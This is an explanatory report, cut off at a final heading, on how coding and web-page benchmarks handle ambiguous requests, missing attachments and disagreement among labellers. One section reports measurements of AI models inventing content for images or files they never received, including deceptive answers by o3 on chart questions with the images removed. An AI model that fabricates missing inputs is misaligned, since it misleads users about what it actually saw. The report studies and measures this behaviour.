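Published counts of underspecified tasks don't all measure unfair grading. The builders of Agentless, a coding agent, inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They found that 10% lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). A developer could well fail such a task through no fault of their own.

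*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, gives a higher figure of 29 out of 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. But it counts a requirement as ambiguous when the request doesn't state it and most models that passed the task skipped it. Since those models still passed, the official tests evidently didn't enforce the requirement.

One request in the audit says that a display should scroll to new text only if it is already "following the end", without defining that phrase. The phrase could mean two things, but the official tests check the display's starting state only with automatic scrolling switched on, when both meanings give the same result. Every solution in the audit passed, so the ambiguity had no effect on the scores.

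### How far unclear requests lower scores

To measure the harm unclear requests do, several research groups have made clear requests unclear while keeping the original tests. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the problems in MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. Incomplete versions omit a necessary detail, ambiguous versions allow more than one reading, and contradictory versions contain conflicting demands. Five researchers checked the results and judged that 93% had the intended defect and 85% read like something a person might write. The team corrected the rest by hand.

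Richter and Papadakis later ran a similar experiment with newer models and a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which a model's first answer passed every test.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
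| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP with extra tests | 79.7 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 12.9 |

Not all of these large drops reflect poor programming. About 95% of GPT-4's programs for the contradictory HumanEval requests ran without errors, so most of the failures were working programs whose behavior didn't match the tests. Sometimes the model had little chance of passing. For example, one altered request is for a function that returns the length of a string as text, but the tests still require a number, so a program that follows the request fails. The contradictory column therefore mainly shows the effect of a mismatch between the request and the unchanged tests.

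Scores fell much less on underspecified versions of two other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 92.9% to 87.9% on HumanEval, and from 30.8% to 28.5% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Richter and Papadakis attribute this to the sample inputs and outputs in those requests, which partly make up for the missing text. This is plausible, but different researchers prepared those versions and may have removed less. Either way, a reviewer should look for examples in a loosely worded request before rejecting it, because one good example can rule out several readings.

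The drop in pass rates caused by ambiguity varies widely between studies. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports an average drop of 7.22 percentage points and a maximum of 32.35. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-4o passed 89.02% of tasks after clarification and 8.94% without it, even though the researchers had corrected mismatched function names so that these would not count against it. The drop depends on how much information the researchers removed, so no single figure can represent the effect of ambiguity.

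Ambiguity can also change rankings, because an ambiguous task favours whichever model guesses the test author's intended meaning. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, GPT-4 lost more than 28 points on one set of tasks, while Qwen-2.5-Coder models lost only about 8.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines cases in which a less specific prompt led to more correct code on the same tests. This is a good reason not to reject a request merely because it could be more detailed.

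### Vague requests for web pages

Vague requests produced the highest scores on WebCoderBench, which grades web pages with checklists and general quality measures. Liu and colleagues labelled 764 of its requests clear, 730 intermediate and 78 vague. A clear request is like a short specification, such as one for a contact form with three named fields and a set message after submission. An intermediate request gives a definite goal but few details, as in "I would like a weather forecast app," and a vague one gives only a loose idea.

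Liu and colleagues report average scores across all the models of 5.98% for vague requests, −0.55% for intermediate ones and −0.02% for clear ones. Each score is a weighted average, over 24 measures, of how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the mean, so 5.98% is about 0.06 of a standard deviation above the mean. The models are close together on this scale, and the gap between vague and clear requests is about as large as the gap between the first-placed model (13.81%) and the third (7.89%).

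Liu and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and concluded that a vague request gives the model more freedom and fewer stated details to violate. If a request says that a contact form must clear after submission, a form that doesn't clear fails. A request for "an engaging homepage for my personal blog" is much harder to fail, because almost any competent page satisfies it.

This explanation makes sense given how checklists work, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. If fewer details led to higher scores, the intermediate requests should have scored between the other two groups, but they scored slightly below both. Liu and colleagues also credited richer detail for the high scores on highly complex requests, only 3 of which were vague. Both explanations could be true, but they attribute high scores to opposite causes. Separate checklist scores for vague and clear requests would help test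 the first explanation, since the advantage should appear there and not in measures such as loading speed. The published breakdown by clarity gives only the overall score.

Seventy-eight requests are also too few for a precise estimate. If the 24 measures vary independently, and the same requests are easy or hard for all the models, the average for the vague group has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. The true advantage could then range from almost nothing to about 12 points.

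Vagueness alone is a poor reason to remove a request from a benchmark like this one, because the grader can accept many different answers. However, a high score on such a request is weak evidence of how carefully a model follows instructions.

A checklist can still be too strict. The one for the Pomodoro timer includes pausing and resetting, which the user never mentioned, but nearly every developer would add both. A request for a tool to improve one's efficiency at work is riskier. If two of the three drafting models proposed a to-do list, "add a task" could end up on the checklist, and a good focus timer would lose marks. The guidelines tell the experts to delete unreasonable points that the user did not mention. The experts should also delete "add a task", because a to-do list is only one of many reasonable ways to meet the request.

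### Requests that only some reviewers recognise

WebCoderBench's annotators had at least three years of development experience, but that would not have helped them recognise "Toilet Man". The same problem affects the benchmark's 105 requests that describe an application by comparison with another. The guidelines' examples include a voting tool like the one in WeChat groups. An annotator who has never used WeChat might reasonably call that request underspecified, even though a daily user would know what to build.

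Familiarity with the codebase also matters when judging bug reports. OpenAI's reviewers for SWE-bench Verified were experienced in Python but not necessarily in the libraries concerned, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase. Without that time, a reviewer could easily mistake an ordinary project convention for a missing requirement.

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers look up unfamiliar names before rejecting a request. This takes a minute or two and prevents the filter from removing requests about things that are popular with people unlike the reviewers. It also suits the benchmark's purpose, because a model may well recognise a reference the reviewers missed.

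Looking up a name doesn't always show what the user wants. "Tetris" identifies both a subject and a program, but "Toilet Man" would identify at most a subject, so even a reviewer who recognised the character could not tell whether the user wanted a game, a fan page or an animation. The request would then be vague rather than incomprehensible, and a sufficiently open-minded grader could still use it.

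### Deciding on a request

A reviewer can decide most cases in three steps:

1. List the plausible readings. These are the different things a competent developer might build with the materials the model receives and nobody to ask.
2. Check which readings the grader would pass. For hidden tests, this means looking at every name, message and value they require. For a checklist, it means looking for entries that fit only some of the readings.
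3. Keep the task if the grader passes every plausible reading. If it fails one, flag the task.

It is best to list the possible readings of the request before looking at the tests or the original fix, because the official answer tends to look obvious in hindsight. The reviewer can then use the codebase and its conventions to rule out readings that no careful developer would choose.

One automatic check for ambiguity is to ask a model for several solutions and see whether they differ. Differences are a useful warning, but a lack of them doesn't show that a request is clear. Richter and Papadakis took ten solutions for each deliberately unclear MBPP request. For 50% to 73% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten behaved identically on the test inputs, often because they followed the same wrong reading (23% to 55% of all the unclear requests).

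Here is how the procedure works on some of the requests above.

| Request | Plausible readings | What the grader passes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14520 | Make `copy` work, phase it out, or document that it has no effect | Phasing it out with one exact message | Flag the request and the test |
| django-15869 | Deprecate the feature with any suitable message | One exact message | Flag the test |
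| DeepSWE scrolling display | Two meanings of "following the end" | Both | Keep |
| Engaging home page for a blog | Many designs | Nearly all, if the checklist is general | Keep |
| "Toilet Man" | Unclear until the reviewer looks up the name | Depends on the checklist | Look it up, then start again |

Reviewers should record which part of the task is at fault, as the table does. Labeling django-15869 only "not usable" would imply that the request was bad, when Pope's request was clear and only the test needs attention.

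## Checking for missing images, links and files

"Make the page look like the attached screenshot" is a clear request, but nobody can grade the answer fairly if the screenshot is missing. Builders therefore need a separate check for anything a request depends on but the model doesn't receive.

### How material goes missing

Material often disappears after the user sends it. A chat service may log the text of a conversation but not the uploads. A privacy filter may delete photographs because they show faces. Web pages go offline or move, so a link that worked when the user sent it may no longer work when a benchmark builder tries it. A link to a shared document may open for the user, who is logged in, but show everyone else a sign-in page.

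In other cases the user never attached anything. Only these requests are incomplete when users send them, and a model in everyday use has to handle them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) mentions failed uploads alongside forgotten images. A failed upload has much the same effect, because the user believes the picture is there but the model receives only text.

The text of a request rarely shows whether the user never attached a file or later processing removed it. WebCoderBench's reviewers rejected the photo wall request because it came with no photos, but the industrial partner had anonymised and filtered the traffic before Liu and colleagues sampled it. The final data set includes 123 requests with images, so the partner's logs kept at least some uploads, but the earlier processing may have removed others, including the photo wall user's pictures. A log entry with each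 upload's name and time would show that the user had attached a file even after the file was gone, so builders who control their own logging should keep one.

### References and content

Liu and colleagues distinguish images and links used as references, such as a screenshot of a layout the user wants to imitate, from those that have to appear in the finished page, such as a company logo. In WebCoderBench, 95 of the 123 image requests and 29 of the 36 link requests used the material as a reference, and the rest used it as page content.

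How much information a task loses when an image, link or file is missing depends on how much the user also wrote down. "A dark dashboard with three charts, like this one" is still usable without the picture, but "build this" is not. Someone who has seen the picture can restore part of the lost information by describing it in writing.

A description is little use when the picture is part of the content that the page has to show. If the user wanted any pleasant landscape for a banner, a different one can be substituted, but a wall of photographs from one group's military training requires those specific photographs.

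Being unable to open a link usually matters more when the link is an example of the site the user wants than when it is where a button should lead. The model can build the button from the address alone, and the button is correct even if the page behind it has closed. To imitate a site, the model needs to see it. WebCoderBench gives models each link as a string of text, so a model without web access has to guess what the site looks like from its address and whatever it learned in training. For that model, the 29 reference links are missing material, even though the requests look complete.

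Link requests nevertheless scored slightly above average, at 1.54%. Perhaps users mostly linked to famous sites, or the checklists included little about the linked pages. With only 36 requests, the result could also be due to chance.

### From detection to repair

The first step is to find every request that refers to something outside its own text. A program can search for web addresses, file names and phrases such as "attached" or "this picture", then compare them with the files present. It will flag some complete requests, such as one for a page where visitors can upload pictures, and miss some incomplete ones, such as "the same but in blue". A builder therefore shouldn't remove flagged requests until reviewers have checked them.

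SWE-bench Lite, an early benchmark filtered on this basis, was released in March 2024 to make testing cheaper. According to SWE-bench, Lite's builders removed every issue that contained an image or an external link, or that referred to another issue, a pull request or a specific commit. They wanted self-contained bug fixes, and the full SWE-bench had enough tasks that they could lose some good ones.

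A request can contain a link without depending on it. For example, the scikit-learn report about the ignored `copy` parameter, which OpenAI reproduces, links to a line of scikit-learn's own code on GitHub, and the address gives the file and line number. A model with the repository can find that line without opening the link, but a ban on external links would still remove the issue. The ban can also leave incomplete requests in a benchmark, as Agentless found in Lite.

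Many of the images that Lite excluded were probably still available on GitHub. Such issues were sound, and leaving them out was a choice about scope. SWE-bench Multimodal, which followed in October 2024, instead included only issues with an image or video in the description or the tests. The issues came from user-facing JavaScript software, such as interactive maps, and SWE-bench now lists 480 of these tasks. A high score on Lite is no evidence that a model can fix a bug reported with a screenshot, which the multimodal set tests directly.

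The second step is to open every file and link. An automatic check that a link responds is not enough, because a sign-in page also responds. Somebody has to compare what opens with what the request describes. Current vision models may be poor at this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested models on questions paired with either a blank image or a real image of the right kind that was not the one the question was about. After training to decline such questions, the models stopped answering when the image was blank, but they still answered some questions when the image was the wrong one. Builders should also save a dated copy of every linked page, or the benchmark will gradually lose material after publication.

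The third step is to ask whether a model could meet the request without the missing item. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, automated a similar check for a benchmark of image questions from Korean online communities. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question with and without the image, and scored both answers from 0 to 10 against a human answer. They discarded the question if the image improved the score by less than one point.

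Choi and colleagues wanted questions that need their images. A benchmark builder who has lost some images wants to find the requests that can be answered without them, but when an image is missing, the builder can run only the half of the test that leaves it out. The builder can still run both halves on requests whose images survive, which gives some idea of the kinds of request that are little affected by losing their images.

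A good score without the image doesn't prove that the image was unnecessary. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks of image and video questions, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images. They could often guess the answers from clues in the questions and patterns in the benchmarks. A web benchmark can have a similar fault if its checklists ignore the pictures. A page that looks nothing like the user's screenshot will then pass, whether or not the model was given the screenshot. Reviewers should read the checklist alongside the request before deciding that a missing image doesn't matter.

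If the request does need the missing item, the best remedy is to restore the original from the logs, a web archive or the page where the user posted it. An archived copy should date from about the time of the request, because the site may have changed since. The next best remedy is a substitute, and every model should get the same one. If neither is possible, the request can't stay among the ordinary scored tasks.

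| Missing item | Use | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a layout to imitate | Reference | The original, or a description by someone who has seen it |
| Link to a site to imitate | Reference | An archived copy from about the same date |
| Landscape for a banner | Content | Any suitable landscape |
| Page behind a button's link | Content | None needed if the request gives the address |
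| Photographs for a commemorative wall | Content | Only the originals |

Anyone who describes a missing image or file without having seen it is guessing. The resulting task may be good, but it is no longer the one the user set.

### Image descriptions for models that cannot see

WebCoderBench uses written substitutes because some of the models it tests, including DeepSeek's, accept only text, not because any of its 123 image requests are missing their images. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe only what was visible in each image, then gave the descriptions to the text-only models in place of the images. They argue that this is fairer than giving those models a zero or excluding them from the image requests.

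That is reasonable for comparing how well models write code from the information they receive. It works less well for choosing a model to handle screenshots. DeepSeek's score on an image request depends partly on how well Gemini read the image, while GPT-4o had to read it directly. A text-only model could therefore outscore one that accepts images, even though a user with a screenshot couldn't rely on the text-only model alone.

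Choi and colleagues provide some evidence that written detail can change a comparison between models. They rewrote their 653 questions to state what users had left to the image, and the six models they tested on both versions gained between 7.8 and 21.7 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%, so the gap between them shrank from about 27 points to 15. WebCoderBench's plainer descriptions probably help less, because the rewrites also added names and background that the images didn't always show. But the descriptions may well narrow the gap too, by stating some of what strong models are better at working out for themselves.

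The effect on WebCoderBench's overall ranking is limited because only 8% of its requests have images. If image descriptions raised a model's score on those requests by 10 points, its overall score would rise by about 0.8. That is still enough to reorder nearly tied models, such as GPT-5-Codex, which accepts images and scored −0.03% overall, and Qwen3-235B, a text-only model that scored −0.04%.

Models did badly on the image requests, averaging −8.68%, compared with 0.85% on text-only requests. Under the same rough assumptions as for the vague requests, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the drop is probably real. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are still unreliable at turning pictures into page structures.

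The drop may have other causes. The average combines models that saw the images with models that read descriptions, so some of the drop may come from details that the descriptions left out. Some may also come from the finished pages, since a page with pictures embedded in its code is larger and may load more slowly. Separate results for the two groups of models, and for reference and content images, would help to distinguish these causes, but Liu and colleagues don't give them.

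The simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to rank all the models on the 1,413 text-only requests and report a separate image score for the models that accept images. Running those models again with descriptions instead of images would also show how much the substitution affects their scores.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

Arena drops image-editing prompts that have no image attached, which makes sense for ordinary scoring. But people forget attachments, and a good model should tell them when something is missing. Keeping some incomplete requests lets a benchmark builder test whether a model points out the missing input or makes it up.

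In one such test, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the older o3 model gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

The improvement didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 on the same kind of test, this time measuring whether the model attempted an answer.

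| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with rules such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the image is missing. That would explain why GPT-5.2 did much worse under strict rules, but not why its rate also rose under lenient ones.

Code benchmarks often have strict output rules. If the grader accepts only an HTML file, the model can report a missing photograph only inside that file. To test whether models detect missing material, a benchmark has to accept written replies as well as code.

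Results from 2026 range from very poor to fairly good. Asadi and colleagues asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Most models did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., August 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 science questions with the images removed. The models mentioned that necessary images were missing in only 9.2% of their 31,248 answers. They had been instructed to give an answer, so some may have been guessing to comply.

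Claude Mythos Preview did much better on a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs".

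These tests used different models and questions, so they can't show exactly how much the prompt matters. But Asadi and colleagues and OpenAI both found large differences between prompts for the same models. A builder should measure the rate with the benchmark's own prompt instead of relying on a published one.

The test also needs complete requests, because a model that always reported missing files would otherwise get a perfect score. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training reduced the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also began to decline some questions about valid images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) checks for this problem by including the original of each picture that has an essential part erased. Nine models detected the missing part in 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited pictures and answered correctly on at least 94%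 of the originals.

A model can flag missing material and still build a web page. For the photo wall request, a good response would be a working page with empty, labelled frames and a note on where to put the photographs. Inventing soldiers to fill the frames would be a bad response, even if the page were well laid out.

Builders can use a request for this test even if they don't know why its attachment is missing, because the model receives the same text whether the user forgot the photographs or the logging system lost them. They need to know the cause only if they also want to report how often users forget attachments.

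## Labelling requests with human reviewers and language models

A benchmark builder has to repeat these checks for hundreds or thousands of requests, and reviewers often disagree about the same request. In one set of 1,699 tasks, the share of requests counted as underspecified is either 4% or 38%, depending only on how the builder combines three reviewers' answers.

### How OpenAI labelled SWE-bench in 2024

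That set comes from SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review a random sample of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Each task went to three reviewers, who independently scored it from 0 to 3 on whether the issue text left out too much and on whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 0 or 1 meant at most a minor problem, while a 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. Reviewers could also report other serious faults, such as tests that a wrong solution could easily pass.

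OpenAI used the highest of the three scores, so a 2 from one reviewer removed a task even if the other two gave it 0. It chose this rule because a reviewer can easily miss a problem, and acknowledged that the filter was "likely to be overzealous".

At least one reviewer flagged the request as underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one flagged the tests as unfair in 61.1%. Filtering for these and other serious faults removed 68.3% of the sample. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI published 500 of them. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

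Many tasks had both main faults. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in total, so at least 31% of all tasks must have been flagged for both. Flags for unclear requests therefore added at most 7 percentage points to the share that flags for the tests alone would have removed. A builder who checked only the wording of the requests would have kept tasks that OpenAI discarded, amounting to 30% of the full sample.

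OpenAI also published the individual labels. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reuses them and reports enough counts to estimate how often the three reviewers agreed.

| Reviewers who flagged the task | Request underspecified | Tests unfair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 | 660 |
| One or two | 589 | 718 |
| All three | 61 | 321 |

All three reviewers agreed on only 61 of the 650 requests that OpenAI treated as underspecified. If OpenAI had required all three to agree, it would have removed 3.6% of the tasks for unclear wording instead of 38.3%. Reviewers agreed more often about unfair tests, perhaps because they could point to a particular line of code.

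### Majority vote or a single objection

Unlike OpenAI, WebCoderBench used a majority vote, removing a request only if at least two of its three reviewers rejected it.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 tasks, of which 300 are flawed. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching a flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A flawed task survives a majority vote if at least two reviewers miss the flaw, which has a probability of

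3 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3³ = 0.216.

Under a majority vote, about 65 of the 300 flawed tasks therefore stay in. Under OpenAI's rule, a flawed task stays in only if all three reviewers miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027, so about 8 stay in. But a sound task also needs all three reviewers to pass it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. The builder loses about 190 of the 700 sound tasks, compared with about 20 under a majority vote.

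| Rule for removal | Tasks kept | Flawed tasks among them | Sound tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 720 | 90 (12.5%) | 70 |
| Majority of three | 745 | 65 (8.7%) | 20 |
| Any one of three objects | 518 | 8 (1.6%) | 190 |
| Any one objects and a fourth person agrees | 718 | 37 (5.2%) | 19 |

Compared with a majority vote, removing tasks after a single objection discards three sound tasks for every extra flawed one. That can be acceptable if the builder has tasks to spare and the lost ones are a random selection, because the benchmark only gets smaller. It is less acceptable if the lost tasks are mostly awkward requests, because the benchmark also becomes less like real use. The single-objection rule suited OpenAI, which had plenty of tasks and wanted to be sure that the remaining ones were feasible. Liu and colleagues wanted their benchmark to reflect what users ask for,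 so a majority vote suited them better.

A majority vote can still be predictably wrong. If only one of the three reviewers recognises "Toilet Man", the other two will outvote the only person who understands the request. A lone objector is also often right about hidden tests. If one reviewer can quote an error message that the tests require but the request never mentions, the fault is real even if the other two overlooked it.

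When reviewers disagree, it is therefore better to look at their reasons than to count their votes. The last row of the table shows the result if a fourth person re-reads every flagged task along with the reviewers' reasons, and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. This keeps about as many sound tasks as a majority vote and far fewer flawed ones, but the fourth person has to re-read 482 tasks.

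To build MobileDev-Bench, a benchmark of phone-app issues, Fakorede and colleagues had two reviewers label each of 541 tasks on OpenAI's scale and settle disagreements by discussion. They removed 134 tasks, or 24.8%. This is much lower than OpenAI's 68.3%, but the tasks were different, so the way disagreements were settled may explain only part of the gap. Discussion lets a reviewer withdraw a mistaken objection, though a confident colleague can also talk someone out of a correct one.

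### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figures in the table depend on reviewers making independent mistakes, which is optimistic. If 60 of the 300 flaws were of a kind that no reviewer notices, and each reviewer caught 87.5% of the other 240, each reviewer would still catch 70% of all the flaws.

A majority vote now keeps 751 tasks, of which 9.4% are flawed, so it does only slightly worse than before. Removing a task on any single objection leaves 571, of which 10.6% are flawed. The flawed share is higher because this rule removes only ten more flawed tasks than the majority vote but still removes 170 more sound ones. If all three reviewers always give the same answer, they are no better than one reviewer under either rule.

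SWE-bench's reviewers seem to have missed the same kind of flaw. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two authors checked the 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted and dropped 148, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the request did not give. Some of the 148 were probably sound, since existing code sometimes determines the message, as with Django's "invalid int value" error. But a fourth reviewer with the same instructions would probably have accepted most of the 148 too.

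Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were still flawed. An error rate that high after three reviews is easier to explain if the reviewers overlooked the same flaws, though the invented example isn't a model of SWE-bench.

Reviewers can also pick up the same mistake from a language model. Liu and colleagues describe a general procedure in which a model proposes labels and people verify them. If they used it to filter WebCoderBench, all three reviewers may have started from the same wrong suggestion. It is safer to show reviewers the model's label, and each other's, only after they have recorded their own.

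When reviewers tend to miss the same problems, adding more reviewers won't help much, but more specific instructions can. The question "Are the tests fair?" leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. The instruction "Copy out every name and message that the tests require, then find each one in the request or the code" takes longer to follow but is much harder to get wrong. Having reviewers of different ages and from different countries helps with references to games, programs or celebrities.

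### Seven criteria for Cookie-Bench

Labelling one task by hand costs about $100 and takes 1.05 person-hours, according to *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*. Those figures are for bug reports, which require the reviewer to read code. A request for a web page should take much less time, but the cost is still a good reason to let a language model do part of the work.

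For the web benchmark Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues had a model check each request against seven criteria. Some failures led to automatic rejection, while others sent the request to a human expert.

| Criterion | A request fails if it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Asks for harmful or illegal content | Rejected |
| Privacy | Contains personal details or passwords | Rejected |
| Scope | Is not for front-end web development | Expert decides |
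| Clear intent | Is too ambiguous or incomplete to build | Expert decides |
| Executability | Cannot run as a self-contained page in a browser | Rejected |
| Outside dependencies | Needs particular links, paid material or a login | Expert decides |
| Logical completeness | Makes incompatible demands or refers to something absent | Rejected |

Leaving clarity to human reviewers is sensible because it is the criterion that depends most on judgement. The executability criterion seems too strict for automatic rejection. It excludes requests that need live data from outside services, yet one of the benchmark's own examples of a task type is a real-time exchange-rate tool. A model that applied the criterion literally would reject that request, although a developer could build the page with made-up rates.

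The experts also re-examined a sample of the model's decisions, including rejections, and could overrule them. This is a good safeguard, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the experts overruled the model. The 90.5% agreement they report between model and human labels is for the category of each request, not the decision to admit it.

Their account of the rejections is also hard to follow. They name outside dependencies and unclear intent as the main causes of automatic rejection among real users' requests, although under the stated rules both should have gone to an expert. The pipeline started with 1,000 candidates, had 964 after removing duplicates, and ended with 1,000 requests. They mention keeping some duplicates on purpose, but readers can't work out from these figures how many requests the seven criteria removed.

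### Cut-off scores in WebDevJudge

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) filtered requests using numerical scores instead of pass-or-fail criteria. To test how well AI models judge web pages, they started with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, each with two pages that models had built for it. Removing exact duplicates left 6,730. The next stage removed requests that were unsafe, scored below 8 out of 10 for interaction or scored below 3 out of 5 for clear intention, leaving 2,460.

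The clarity cut-off was lenient enough to keep requests that scored 3, which meant a general idea that was vague and lacked essential information. The interaction cut-off was strict enough to exclude "site for selling craft chocolate bars", which the scoring instructions gave a 5, while "Build a game of chess" got a 9. The chocolate shop request is clear and feasible, so excluding it was a choice about scope. Li and colleagues give only one total for the whole stage, so readers can't tell how many of the 4,270 excluded requests were unclear and how many asked for simple pages.

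A later stage removed another 747 requests because a page a model built for them did not load properly. This is reasonable for testing judges, who need two working pages to compare. In a benchmark of how well models write code, the same step would remove the requests that are hardest for models and raise every score.

### A cautious filter in SWE-rebench V2

Builders can test an automated filter against published human labels, such as OpenAI's, before relying on it. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) needed to filter tens of thousands of tasks for training models, so they compared several prompts on OpenAI's 1,699 labelled tasks. They measured precision, the share of tasks flagged by the filter that humans also flagged, and recall, the share of tasks flagged by humans that the filter also flagged. The last column below is calculated from precision and recall.

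| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Share of remaining tasks that are underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 38% |
| Verified, based on OpenAI's instructions | 0.75 | 0.24 | 33% |
| Verified+, with extra advice | 0.66 | 0.40 | 30% |
| Verified-E, with the official fix and tests | 0.83 | 0.10 | 36% |

Badertdinov and colleagues chose Verified-E because they cared most about precision. It would flag about 78 of the 1,699 tasks, and about 65 of those flags would match the human label. But it would miss nearly 590 other tasks that human reviewers flagged. The remaining tasks would be hardly any clearer overall, so Verified-E is a weak filter for a benchmark when used alone.

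Verified-E was also the only one of these prompts to show the model the official fix and tests, and with it the model found less than half as many underspecified requests as with the basic prompt. Hindsight is a plausible explanation, and it may affect models as much as people.

The low recall is partly due to the human labels. Badertdinov and colleagues counted a request as underspecified if any of OpenAI's three reviewers flagged it. A filter that found only the 61 requests that all three flagged would have a recall of just 0.09, despite finding every undisputed case. Builders who test a filter this way should report recall separately for unanimous and disputed labels.

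The final filter used three models and kept a task only if all of them rated its description as adequate. It removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks (20%). The paper also reports a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.06 for a "consensus" of three models, but these figures seem to come from removing a task only when all three models objected. A recall of 0.06 makes sense only under that rule, because removing a task when any model objects should find more faults than a single model does, and the single model in that comparison had a recall of 0.22. The published figures therefore don't measure the final filter's accuracy.

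### Learning from earlier labels

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026) introduces Exlabel, a filter that uses past human decisions. During training, a language model labels a task, compares its label with the human label and writes a short lesson about what it got right or wrong. One lesson is that tests should not reject reasonable alternative solutions. The model stores each lesson and can revise or delete older ones. To label a new task, it retrieves ten lessons from similar tasks and uses the three most relevant.

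The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. For spotting unclear requests, Exlabel's F1 ranged from 51.9% to 64.7% on Python tasks, depending on the underlying model, and from 25.4% to 37.5% on tasks in seven other languages. On average, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear requests and 15.1% of tasks with adequate tests. It had a higher F1 than SPICE and the other methods in every comparison.

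The published rates can be turned back into counts, which are easier to interpret. These are for Exlabel with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What Exlabel looked for | Flawed tasks found | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests, Python | 11 of 18 | 7 of 282 |
| Unclear requests, other languages | 9 of 26 | 32 of 547 |
| Inadequate tests, Python | 52 of 56 | 23 of 109 |
| Inadequate tests, other languages | 37 of 62 | 86 of 286 |

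In the second row, Exlabel wrongly flagged only 6% of the clear requests, but nearly four out of five of its flags were wrong because the set contained so few unclear requests. Its results for Python tests are much better. A person who re-read only the 75 tasks it flagged could restore the 23 sound ones, leaving only 4 inadequate tests undetected.

These results probably overstate how well Exlabel performs, because the test sets contain only tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed. The test set for the clarity of Python requests leaves out the 589 tasks on which OpenAI's reviewers disagreed, and those are the tasks a benchmark builder would most like help with.

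Labelling 5,000 tasks with Exlabel cost about $35, whereas human labels at $100 each would have cost $500,000. In the Exlabel paper, a small model trained on solutions to the tasks that Exlabel kept solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% when all 5,000 tasks were used. This is good evidence that the filter selects useful training material, but it doesn't show that each removal was correct.

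Automated filters don't all detect the same faults. *PAIChecker* (2026) compares its own flags with SPICE's on 644 tasks. PAIChecker flagged 281 and SPICE flagged 143, but they shared only 78, and about 62 would be expected to overlap by chance. PAIChecker checks whether the official fix matches the issue. It flagged one task because the official fix introduced a new bug, which SPICE's checks for clarity and test quality missed. A benchmark builder should therefore choose a filter based on the faults it detects, and should not judge whether it works by how well it agrees with a different filter.

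Filtering requests with a model may also bias the benchmark in that model's favour. If the model removes the requests that it labels unclear, it probably removes some that it would have answered badly. Using a filter model that is not being tested reduces this problem.

### Running a labelling project

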